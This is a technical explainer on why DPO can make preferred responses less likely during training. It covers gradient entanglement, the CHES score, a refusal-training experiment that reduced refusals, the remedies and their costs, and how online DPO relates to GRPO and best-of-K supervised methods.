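A pairwise loss depends only on the margin, and a margin can grow while both responses become less likely. Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and gives each response in a pair a probability of 0.1. After training with a beta of 0.1, the preferred response has a probability of 0.01 and the dispreferred one $10^{-10}$. The first has fallen by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of a billion, so the margin is $0.1 \times \ln 10^{8}$, or about 1.84. The loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.147 even though the preferred response has become less likely. The weight factor has also shrunk from 0.5 to 0.137, which weakens the gradient that might still raise the preferred response's probability.

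The loss would be the same if the preferred response had stayed at 0.1 and the dispreferred one had fallen to $10^{-9}$. In the earlier outcome, where both responses became less likely, responses outside the pair went from 80% of the probability to 99%, and the loss doesn't control which responses those are.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss during training. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

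### How the two gradients interfere

The cause lies in the difference factor. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so it changes each log-probability through both gradients. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. For a small step they obtain

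$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times beta times the weight factor. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step always widens the gap between the two log-probabilities. It doesn't always raise the preferred response.

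Suppose $g_w$ has length 1 and $g_l$ has length 2. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4, their inner product is 0.8 and the preferred response gains $0.2C$. If the cosine is 0.8, the inner product is 1.6, so the preferred response loses $0.6C$ and the dispreferred one loses $2.4C$. In general, the preferred response becomes less likely when the cosine exceeds $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. If the gradients have equal lengths, a small step cannot make the preferred response less likely, however similar the gradients are.

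When the preferred and dispreferred responses have nearly identical gradients, the model barely updates. If the gradients point the same way but differ in length, the update can be sizeable, but it moves the probabilities of both responses in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues observed that the dispreferred response often has the longer gradient, which makes both responses less likely. One likely reason is that unlikely tokens have larger gradients, since the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. A longer response also adds up more token gradients. When the preferred response has the longer gradient, both responses can become more likely, which is a problem if the purpose of training is to stop the model from giving an unsafe answer.

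The wording of a preference pair affects how much the gradients of its two answers overlap. The gradients from a shared opening cancel exactly, but those from a shared ending don't, because the text before it differs. For example, the preferred answer might be "Positive sentiment" and the dispreferred answer "Negative sentiment", with the model giving "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The preferred answer then raises the logit of "sentiment" with a strength of 0.1, and the dispreferred answer lowers it with a strength of 0.2. To the extent that the network treats the two contexts alike, "sentiment" becomes less likely after both.

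Yuan and colleagues proved a version of this for responses that differ in one token. One DPO step leaves the probability of the shared opening unchanged, raises the probability of the preferred token where the responses differ, and lowers the probability of every later token in the preferred response. The preferred response's overall probability therefore falls more when the shared ending is longer. They assumed that the model is at least as confident of that ending after the preferred token as after the dispreferred one.

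In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. With one-word answers, the preferred answer became more likely during training. When both answers also included the word "sentiment", the preferred answer became less likely, and adding "sentiment based on my judgement" lowered its probability further. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

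### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues found that the preferred response can become less likely even when each response is a single token, so shared endings cannot be the whole explanation. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability at the start and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs.

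| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Start | After the fall | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 | 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" and a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
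| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and variants of "Sure" |

The preferred response's probability fell most in Llama-3-8B, but this was benign because the probability moved to tokens with the same meaning, such as "yes" without a capital or "Yes" after a space. The shift was catastrophic when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

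Earlier work attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. These runs used one training example with single-token responses, and Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in the preferred response's likelihood in base models without SFT and when they replaced DPO with IPO. These factors may make displacement worse, but it can happen without them.

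Their explanation starts from the unembeddings, the vectors whose dot products with the hidden vector give the logits. Write $W_z$ for the unembedding of token $z$. Training on the pair moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_w - W_l$, so it helps every token whose unembedding points that way. The pressure on the preferred token is more strongly downward the larger this sum is:

$$W_w \cdot W_l \;+ \sum_{z \neq w,\,l} \pi_z\; W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

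A small example shows how "Yes" can become more likely than "No". The unembeddings are (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes", and the hidden vector starts at (2, 4). The first coordinate roughly represents how strongly a word negates. The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−1, 1), away from negation, and "Yes" lies further in that direction than "No" does. The table shows what happens as training moves the hidden vector in this direction, with the unembeddings fixed and a beta of 0.1.

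| Steps along (−1, 1) | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Loss | Weight factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.513 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.00004 | 0.88 | 0.437 | 0.35 |

The logit of "No" stays constant because its unembedding is perpendicular to the direction of movement. The logit of "Never" falls and that of "Yes" rises. Although the loss improves at every step, by the last row the model nearly always answers "Yes", which the pair was meant to rule out.

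Yuan and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this. With single-token responses, it says, DPO always raises the probability of the preferred token and lowers that of the dispreferred one. But the theorem assumes that the hidden vectors are frozen and only the last layer learns. In that case, training adds a multiple of the hidden vector to the preferred token's unembedding and subtracts the same multiple from the dispreferred token's, so no other token's logit changes. In a real network, the hidden vectors change too. The last layer's update raises the preferred token's logit, but updates to the layers below can raise a different token's logit instead, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. That may be why the preferred word became more likely in GPT-2 small and less likely in the other three models.

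### Predicting displacement from a pair

For longer responses, the hidden vectors at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), that one can compute before training. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

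$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score is the entanglement formula for the preferred response with its sign reversed and the sums $H_w$ and $H_l$ in place of the gradients. A high score predicts that the preferred response will become less likely. If $H_w$ is (3, 0), the score is 9 when $H_l$ is (6, 0), zero when the two are identical and −9 when $H_l$ is (0, 3). The exact theory multiplies each pair of hidden vectors by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets these coefficients to 1 because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets examined.

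To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher CHES scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, had suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. Here, neither edit distance nor a comparison of only the final hidden vectors predicted displacement. So word-for-word overlap can cause displacement, as in the sentiment experiment, but it poorly predicts where displacement happens in ordinary data.

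The score tends to be high when the dispreferred response is longer than the preferred one. Inner products between the hidden vectors of different responses are nearly always positive (over 99% of them for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in the dispreferred response adds to the score. Razin and colleagues normalised the score by response length before using it to select data.

### Training to refuse that produced compliance

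Displacement matters most when the responses that gain probability are harmful. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe prompts, the model wrote two responses. A judge model labelled each as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, the researchers used a reward model to choose between them.

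DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so the drop was not a side effect of training for helpfulness, which is a common cause of reduced safety.

Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on such a pair, like training on "No" over "Never", teaches the model which refusal is better but makes both less likely, so compliance can become more likely. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals both had high CHES scores, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. DPO worked as intended, with no displacement, on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models.

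### Explanations based on unequal gradients

Other researchers attribute the fall to an imbalance in how DPO affects the two responses. *3D-Properties* argues that DPO pushes the dispreferred response down much faster than it pushes the preferred one up, and that training eventually does little except suppress the dispreferred response. Feng and colleagues' *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) takes a similar view. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* treats the same imbalance as the root cause of DPO's weaknesses.

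This argument depends on differentiating the loss with respect to the probabilities, which a network does not adjust directly. At the end of the example that opened this section, the derivative with respect to the probability has a magnitude of about 1.4 for the preferred response and 140 million for the dispreferred one. With respect to the log-probabilities, both derivatives have a magnitude of 0.014.

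The imbalance account also does not easily explain the single-token runs. For simplicity, *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* assumes that the gradients of different responses' logits are nearly orthogonal and similar in length. Under that assumption, training on one pair always makes the preferred response more likely. The paper argues that random vectors in a large network would be close to orthogonal, and it reports a negative average correlation. But Yuan and colleagues found that the two responses had clearly similar gradients when the text shared an ending. Overlap between gradients is a more convincing explanation than imbalance for why the preferred response becomes less likely.

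The probability of the dispreferred response usually falls faster than that of the preferred one, and this observation doesn't depend on the argument about derivatives. In a toy experiment in *3D-Properties*, a small network learned to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. The probabilities of the preferred responses rose at first, then declined as those of the dispreferred responses approached zero, and the lost probability moved to responses that never appeared in the data. The network trained on the same pairs for 500 epochs, far longer than is normal for DPO, so the experiment exaggerates the pattern.

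### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025) offers a different account of where the lost probability goes. Lowering the probability of a response that is already unlikely can concentrate probability on whatever output is currently most likely. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes this squeezing effect as a counterintuitive result of pushing responses down in the wrong circumstances.

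The softmax explains why the preferred response can become less likely. A step that lowers $\log \pi_l$ reduces the logit of the penalised token $l$ and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 penalises the last one. The probabilities become 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The penalised token lost only 0.008, so most of the top token's gain of 0.10 came from the two in between. If the penalised token had started at 0.6, with the rest shared in the same proportions, the step would have raised the probabilities of all three other tokens.

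A preferred response that is not the model's most likely output can therefore lose probability just because DPO keeps penalising an unlikely alternative. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) attribute unstable training in models that handle both images and text to this effect, and argue that the weight factor shrinks too slowly to prevent it. A pair whose weight has dropped to 0.1 or 0.2 has a small loss, but its gradient still noticeably pushes down the probability of a response that the model would hardly ever write.

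However, the calculation above is for a step that only pushes down. At the first token where the two responses differ, DPO pushes one token up and another down in the same context, and their effects on all other logits cancel exactly. Squeezing can still operate at later positions, where each response has its own preceding text, or through the parameters that different contexts share. Wang, Wang and colleagues make a related objection in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2026 version). They accept the effect for a single step and for training that only pushes responses down, but argue that one cannot simply extend it to a whole DPO run, where the positive and negative parts interact and the model keeps changing.

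### A wrong direction instead of a vanishing gradient

Likelihood displacement is mostly a different failure from the vanishing policy gradient. When a policy gradient is tiny, the policy barely changes, and following the exact gradient in small enough steps never lowers the expected reward, whereas following DPO's exact gradient can. In the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", suppose "No" earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The expected reward falls from 0.87 to 0.12 while the weight factor is still 0.35 and the difference factor has its full size. Taking smaller steps would slow this fall but not prevent it.

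Displacement and vanishing gradients are related in two ways. First, if the gradients of the two responses are nearly identical in both direction and length, the difference factor approaches zero, much as the policy gradient does when sampled responses score alike. Second, saturation can make displacement harder to undo. The weight factor shrinks as the margin grows, whether the preferred response has become more or less likely, so the pair then provides little signal for a recovery. But a stronger signal from DPO would not necessarily help, because the difference factor would still point in the same direction.

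### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies give the gradient of the preferred response more weight than that of the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues show how the ratio of the first weight to the second, $\rho$, affects both responses. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses' log-probabilities, the preferred response becomes more likely when $g_w \cdot g_l$ is below $\rho\,\|g_w\|^2$, but the dispreferred one becomes less likely only when $g_w \cdot g_l$ is below $\|g_l\|^2/\rho$. Raising $\rho$ therefore makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

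**DPO-Positive.** Pal and colleagues subtract a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(m_\theta - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

While the preferred response is above its starting probability, the method is identical to ordinary DPO. Once the response drops below that probability, its coefficient grows from $\beta$ to $\beta + \lambda$, and the weight factor rises because the penalty reduces the effective margin. The method adds another setting, $\lambda$, and it penalises harmless falls, such as a shift from "Yes" to "yes", as strongly as harmful ones.

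Adding an SFT loss, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss gives the preferred response's log-probability an extra upward gradient whose weight stays constant as the margin grows. It also trains the policy to imitate the preferred responses, so its benefit is limited by their quality. On their refusal task, Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but improved the refusal rate less than removing the pairs that caused the drop.

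**Rebalanced gradients.** *3D-Properties* proposes Flex-DPO, which uses a smaller beta for the dispreferred response. In a poetry-writing test with the beta for the preferred response fixed at 0.1, performance stopped improving consistently once the other beta went below 0.08. The paper warns that with too small a value, training behaves like SFT and generalises less well. Balanced-DPO, from *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, multiplies the preferred log ratio by $\lambda_w$ and the dispreferred one by $1-\lambda_w$, where

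$$\lambda_w = \frac{s_l}{s_w + s_l}$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and dispreferred responses. The next table applies these methods to the opening example, after the preferred response's probability has fallen to 0.01 and the dispreferred one's to $10^{-10}$. It treats $\lambda_w$ as a constant.

| Method | Push up on preferred | Push down on dispreferred | Ratio |
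|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Flex-DPO, smaller beta of 0.08 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 1.25 |
| Balanced-DPO | 0.038 | 0.008 | 5 |
| DPO with an SFT term, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.114 | 0.014 | 8.3 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.674 | 0.061 | 11 |

For the earlier gradients, with lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the preferred response becomes more likely if the ratio is above 1.6, and the dispreferred one becomes less likely if it is below 2.5. Flex-DPO's ratio at this setting is too low to stop the preferred response from becoming less likely, while the three methods below it in the table have ratios high enough to make both responses more likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest setting the ratio to $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is 2 here and always satisfies both conditions for a single pair. This would require measuring the two gradients separately during training, and updates from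 other pairs could still interfere.

Balanced-DPO did better than DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On the SafeRLHF dataset, its helpfulness score rose from −0.69 to 0.78 and its harm score fell from −1.94 to −4.13. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, helpfulness barely changed and harm fell. These results don't establish that balance caused the improvement, because when both responses are equally likely, $\lambda_w$ is one half and the loss is the same as DPO with half the beta, which lets the policy move further. The formula also gives the preferred response less weight if it starts out less likely than the dispreferred one, which is when increasing its likelihood matters most. A cruder balancing method that had performed best on synthetic data became unstable on the real datasets.

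Zhang and colleagues instead reduce the push on dispreferred responses that are already unlikely, much as Gradient-Gated DPO does. They multiply the dispreferred response's log ratio by

$$w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a_l - \ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $a_l$ is the response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}$ is the level at which the multiplier is one half and $\tau$ controls how sharply it changes. With the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL, their full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely image captions match human ones, against 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for SFT. The full method also includes a modified SFT stage, which is meant to keep the model from rejecting bad responses too confidently. As written, the formula for that stage does the reverse, since it penalises the model for giving those responses too much probability. This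 makes it harder to say why the combination works, although Zhang and colleagues report that their ablations attribute most of the gain to the multiplier.

A developer can also drop the pairs that cause displacement, without changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Scoring takes only one pass of the model over the dataset. The main drawback is that at least 85% of the pairs had to be discarded. On this task, the discarded pairs mostly compared two refusals or two harmful answers, so they were of little use for learning when to refuse. But if a developer wants a model to learn fine distinctions between two good answers, pairs of similar answers may be the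 ones that matter. The scores also depend on the model, so a ranking made before training may be out of date by the end.

### When a fall is harmless or useful

Most likelihood displacement may be harmless. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions even though displacement is common, which suggests that the lost probability often goes to equally good responses. The preferred response is also only the better of two, so if the model wrote both, a good policy might rarely produce either.

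Even the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective can make a preferred response less likely. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495, and their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy gives A about 75% and B about 25%. B would be preferred to C in a pair, but its probability should still fall by about half because A is better than both. A remedy that kept B at its original probability would prevent this improvement. However, if a DPO dataset contains only "B over C", it can't be used to determine whether the probability B loses should go to A or to something worse than C.

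Making dispreferred responses less likely may also be useful in itself. Wang and colleagues split the DPO gradient into the part that raises preferred responses and the part that lowers dispreferred ones. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback, collected the final model's answers to held-out prompts, and then measured at earlier checkpoints whether each part was moving the model towards those answers.

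For prompts like those in training, the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers. For prompts from a different dataset, the positive part at first moved the model towards its final answers and the negative part moved it away, but these effects later reversed.

Moving away from the final answers is not necessarily bad, since those answers may not be the best available. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the negative part early in one training run and the positive part late in another, when each was working against the final answers. Both changes lowered the win rate. They concluded that each part restrains the other, somewhat like a regulariser. They then tried a schedule that starts with only the positive part and gradually shifts to only the negative part. Averaged over three runs each, its win rate on AlpacaEval was higher than DPO's with both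 models and with Llama3-8B.

The experiments measured answer quality and did not test whether reducing displacement would have helped. Still, the negative part helped late in training, which is a reason for caution about methods that weaken it as dispreferred responses become unlikely, since that usually happens late in training too.

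## What changes when the training responses come from the model itself

In the three-response example, DPO learned quickly because the dataset paired A, the good response the policy almost never gives, with each of the bad ones. In online DPO, the current policy writes both responses, a judge picks the better one, and training takes a step on that pair before sampling again. The judge can be a person, a reward model or a program. Online pairs reflect the policy's current mistakes, and online training often does better on benchmarks. But the gradient depends on which responses the policy samples, as in reinforcement finetuning.

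### The first online step is a policy gradient

Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two independent samples from the policy, $p^*$ the true probability that the judge prefers $y_1$, and $m$ the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. As with fixed pairs, the average DPO update over the judge's choice is $\beta\,(p^* - \sigma(m))$ times the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)$. What changes online is the average over pairs, because the policy now decides how often each response appears. Swapping $y_1$ and $y_2$ reverses the sign of both $p^* - \sigma(m)$ and the gradient and leaves their product unchanged, so the two responses contribute equally to the average. Gradient descent therefore moves the parameters along

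$$2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(w(y) - \hat w(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $w(y)$ is the response's win rate against the policy, which is the chance that the judge prefers it to a fresh sample. The implicit rewards predict a win rate of $\hat w(y)$, the average of $\sigma(m)$ over the same comparisons.

At the reference model every margin is zero, so $\hat w(y)$ is 0.5 for every response and acts as a constant baseline. The first update is $2\beta$ times a policy gradient in which the reward is the win rate. The theorem on small reward standard deviation also limits this update, to $12\,\beta L \gamma\,\mathrm{std}(w)^{2/3}$. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the standard deviation of the win rate is at most a quarter of the reward standard deviation, because the logistic function's slope never exceeds one quarter. Online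 DPO therefore has a small expected gradient on the same prompts where reinforcement finetuning does.

As with fixed pairs, a judge that always picks the higher score gives a clear signal even when the rewards are close. If three equally likely responses score 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, their win rates are 83%, 50% and 17%. Such a judge does not help when all or nearly all of the responses have the same score.

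Once the policy moves, the predicted win rates start to cancel the true ones. If reward differences and margins are both small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, and the update is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[V(x;\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is the gradient of the RLHF objective, multiplied by $\beta/2$.

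For IPO, the link to the policy gradient is exact throughout training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expected online IPO update points in the same direction as the self-play update, where a policy maximises its win rate against a frozen copy of itself, minus a KL penalty. The result needs no approximation because IPO's weight is a linear function of the margin. DPO's weight is nonlinear, and the paper also shows that online DPO and online IPO generally converge to different policies.

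Two methods with the same expected gradient can still differ in how noisy their gradient estimates are. A pairwise update uses both samples, which reduces the variance under a condition that Calandriello and colleagues give. In their summarisation experiment with a 770-million-parameter model, online IPO won 62% of a judge model's comparisons with a closely related method that updates on only one of the two samples. It won 79% against an ordinary policy gradient method, but noise may explain only part of that gap. The policy gradient method learned from a reward model instead of a preference model, and the search for its best checkpoint was less extensive.

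### The rare good response, sampled online

In the three-response example, where A starts with probability 0.001, the expected derivative for A's logit is about 0.0001 when pairs are sampled from the policy, compared with 0.05 for a fixed pair containing A. The 0.0001 figure assumes a judge who always prefers A to the other two. If the judge followed the Bradley–Terry model and preferred A 73% of the time, the derivative would be about half as large, or 0.00005.

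The next table assumes the judge who always prefers A, and uses exact expected gradients and a learning rate of 1, as before.

| Source of the pairs | Derivative for A's logit, A at 0.001 | Derivative for A's logit, A at 0.00001 | Steps until A reaches 50%, from 0.001 | Steps until A reaches 50%, from 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset with "A over B" and "A over C" | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 110 | about 220 |
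| Both responses from the current policy | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | about 7,000 | about 700,000 |

The policy gradient needed about 670 steps from the same starting point. Online DPO takes ten times as many only because beta scales down its updates, and a learning rate of 10 would make up for that. But the number of steps still grows a hundredfold when A becomes a hundred times rarer, whatever the learning rate.

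In a real run, the gradients in the training logs may look normal in size even though the average gradient is small. About 99.8% of the sampled pairs don't contain A. When the policy samples B and C and the judge has to choose, the label is random, but DPO still takes a step of ordinary size, moving B's logit by 0.05 in one direction and C's by 0.05 in the other. These steps cancel on average, so the policy drifts without improving. GRPO's gradient on such a pair is exactly zero, and online DPO's would be too if developers dropped ties.

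### GRPO as a comparison between samples

One can also start from GRPO and arrive at DPO. Suppose a group of $G$ responses contains $G_+$ correct and $G_-$ wrong ones. Without clipping, GRPO's update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{G_+ G_-}}{G}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and wrong responses. In a group of two with one correct answer, this is half the difference between the two gradients. DPO's first step on the same pair is that difference times $\beta/2$, so the two updates are identical apart from a constant factor.

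Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, conclude from this kind of argument that GRPO is in effect DPO with online data. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for binary rewards, showing that both gradients combine the same pairwise differences and differ only in their positive weights.

However, DPO's weight shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference model, while GRPO's depends on the share of correct answers in the group. The equivalence also assumes that both methods train on the same pairs. On a prompt that the policy never solves, GRPO has no correct response to compare with the incorrect ones, so it gives no gradient, but DPO can still learn from a correct response that someone else wrote.

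Wu and colleagues tested the idea by reducing GRPO's group size from 16 to 2. They report that this kept 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the sampled responses and 21% of the training time. Groups of two may not work as well on hard prompts. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, a pair contains one success and one failure with probability $2p(1-p)$, and averaging over all pairs gives exactly the ordinary policy gradient. Pairs therefore don't give hard prompts the extra weight that larger groups do. At a success rate of one in ten thousand, that weight makes the average update from groups of 16 about four times as large as the true gradient. At a success rate of 10%, about 82% of pairs give no gradient, compared with 19% of groups of 16.

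One explanation for GRPO's success is that it reduces noise. Two answers to the same prompt from the same model often have similar gradients, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share. With the best coefficient on the subtracted gradient, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the gradients. Overlapping gradients can make the preferred response less likely in DPO, but here the overlap helps by making the estimate less noisy, although it cannot enlarge a true gradient that is small.

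### Preference variance

Human labels are expensive, so it would help to know in advance which prompts will produce a useful DPO gradient. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a counterpart to the reward standard deviation for this purpose. The preference variance of a prompt is the variance of $\sigma(m)$, the preference probability that the implicit rewards predict, over pairs of responses from the policy. Their main theorem is

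$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\| \;\le\; 8\,\beta L \gamma\;\mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}$$

The proof adapts the 2023 proof for policy gradients, with predicted preferences in place of rewards.

The theorem does not hold for labelled preference pairs. At the start of training every margin is zero, so $\sigma(m)$ is one half for every pair and the preference variance is zero on every prompt. The theorem implies that the gradient is then zero too, so DPO could never take its first step, but the pair "A over B" has a derivative of 0.05 at that point.

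The gradient formula at the beginning of the proof is wrong because it treats $y_w$ and $y_l$ as independent samples from the policy, with no judge to decide which is preferred. This is equivalent to labelling every pair with a coin toss. It leaves only the part of the DPO update that pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and that part is indeed zero when the policy has not yet moved away from the reference model.

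A correct bound has to include the true preferences. Let $d = p^* - \sigma(m)$ be the gap between the true and predicted preference probabilities. Its average over sampled pairs is zero, and no response's log-probability has a gradient larger than $2L\gamma$, so

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\| \;\le\; 4\,\beta L \gamma\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[d]}$$

This follows directly because the average size of $d$ is never larger than its standard deviation. The same argument limits the policy gradient to $2L\gamma\,\mathrm{std}$, which is tighter than the 2023 bound. For online DPO, the corrected bound means that a prompt has a small gradient if the policy already predicts which of its own responses the judge will prefer. At the reference model, where every prediction is one half, the gradient is small if the judge has no clear preference within most pairs.

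The selection method is sounder than the theorem. Guo and colleagues sample five responses from the initial model and estimate the preference probabilities with a separate reward model. This approximates the variance of the true preferences, which is the right quantity at the start of training. Even then, an upper bound can only identify prompts that are unlikely to help, because the gradient on the others may still be small.

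They trained two models on each of two prompt sets, using the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, the highest-variance half beat the random half in all four settings, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Each training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, so prompts with more variance also tended to supply pairs with a clearer difference in quality.

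In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's original labelled pairs. Training on only the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset and 24.2% before training. The standard errors are typically one to two points, so a difference of 0.6 points is no evidence that the smaller dataset was better. Matching the full dataset with a tenth of the prompts would save a lot of labelling, but they did not report a run on a random 10% of prompts, which might have done nearly as well.

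Guo and colleagues also compared selecting prompts by preference variance with choosing those that have the largest reward gap between any two responses. Preference variance gave better results on both datasets with all three sizes of reward model. Their win rates don't show that its advantage grows significantly when the reward model is small and less reliable, as they claim. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the advantage was 2.0 points with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.0 with the 1-billion-parameter one.

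### Imitating the best samples

Several of the methods that Razin and colleagues listed alongside DPO in 2023 train on scored responses with a supervised loss. RAFT, from Dong and colleagues, samples $K$ responses to a prompt, runs SFT on the one with the highest reward, then repeats with the updated policy. ReST, from Gulcehre and colleagues, samples a large set of responses and finetunes on those above a reward threshold. It raises the threshold over several rounds of finetuning before it samples again.

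Quark, from Lu and colleagues, also keeps the bad responses. It sorts all the responses into bins by reward and trains the model to write each response given a token that identifies its bin. At test time, the model receives the token for the best bin. Hu and colleagues apply similar ideas to a fixed set of scored responses, comparing filtering, weighting each response by the exponential of its reward, and conditioning on the reward much as Quark does.

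SFT has a large gradient when its target is unlikely, but this doesn't guarantee that RAFT avoids vanishing gradients, because its targets are the policy's own samples. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's samples before selection is zero, so training on all of them doesn't change the model on average. All the learning comes from the selection. If every response earns the same reward, the best of $K$ is a random sample, and the expected gradient is zero however large $K$ is. Each step still has a gradient of ordinary size, as with online DPO on ties, but the steps add up to random drift.

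In the three-response example with $K = 8$, the chance that at least one sample is A is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.008. The expected derivative for A's logit is this chance minus A's probability, or about 0.007. The table shows how this derivative grows with $K$.

| Responses sampled per prompt | Derivative for A's logit, A at 0.001 | Derivative for A's logit, A at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
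| 8 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.0006 |
| 1,024 | 0.64 | 0.010 |

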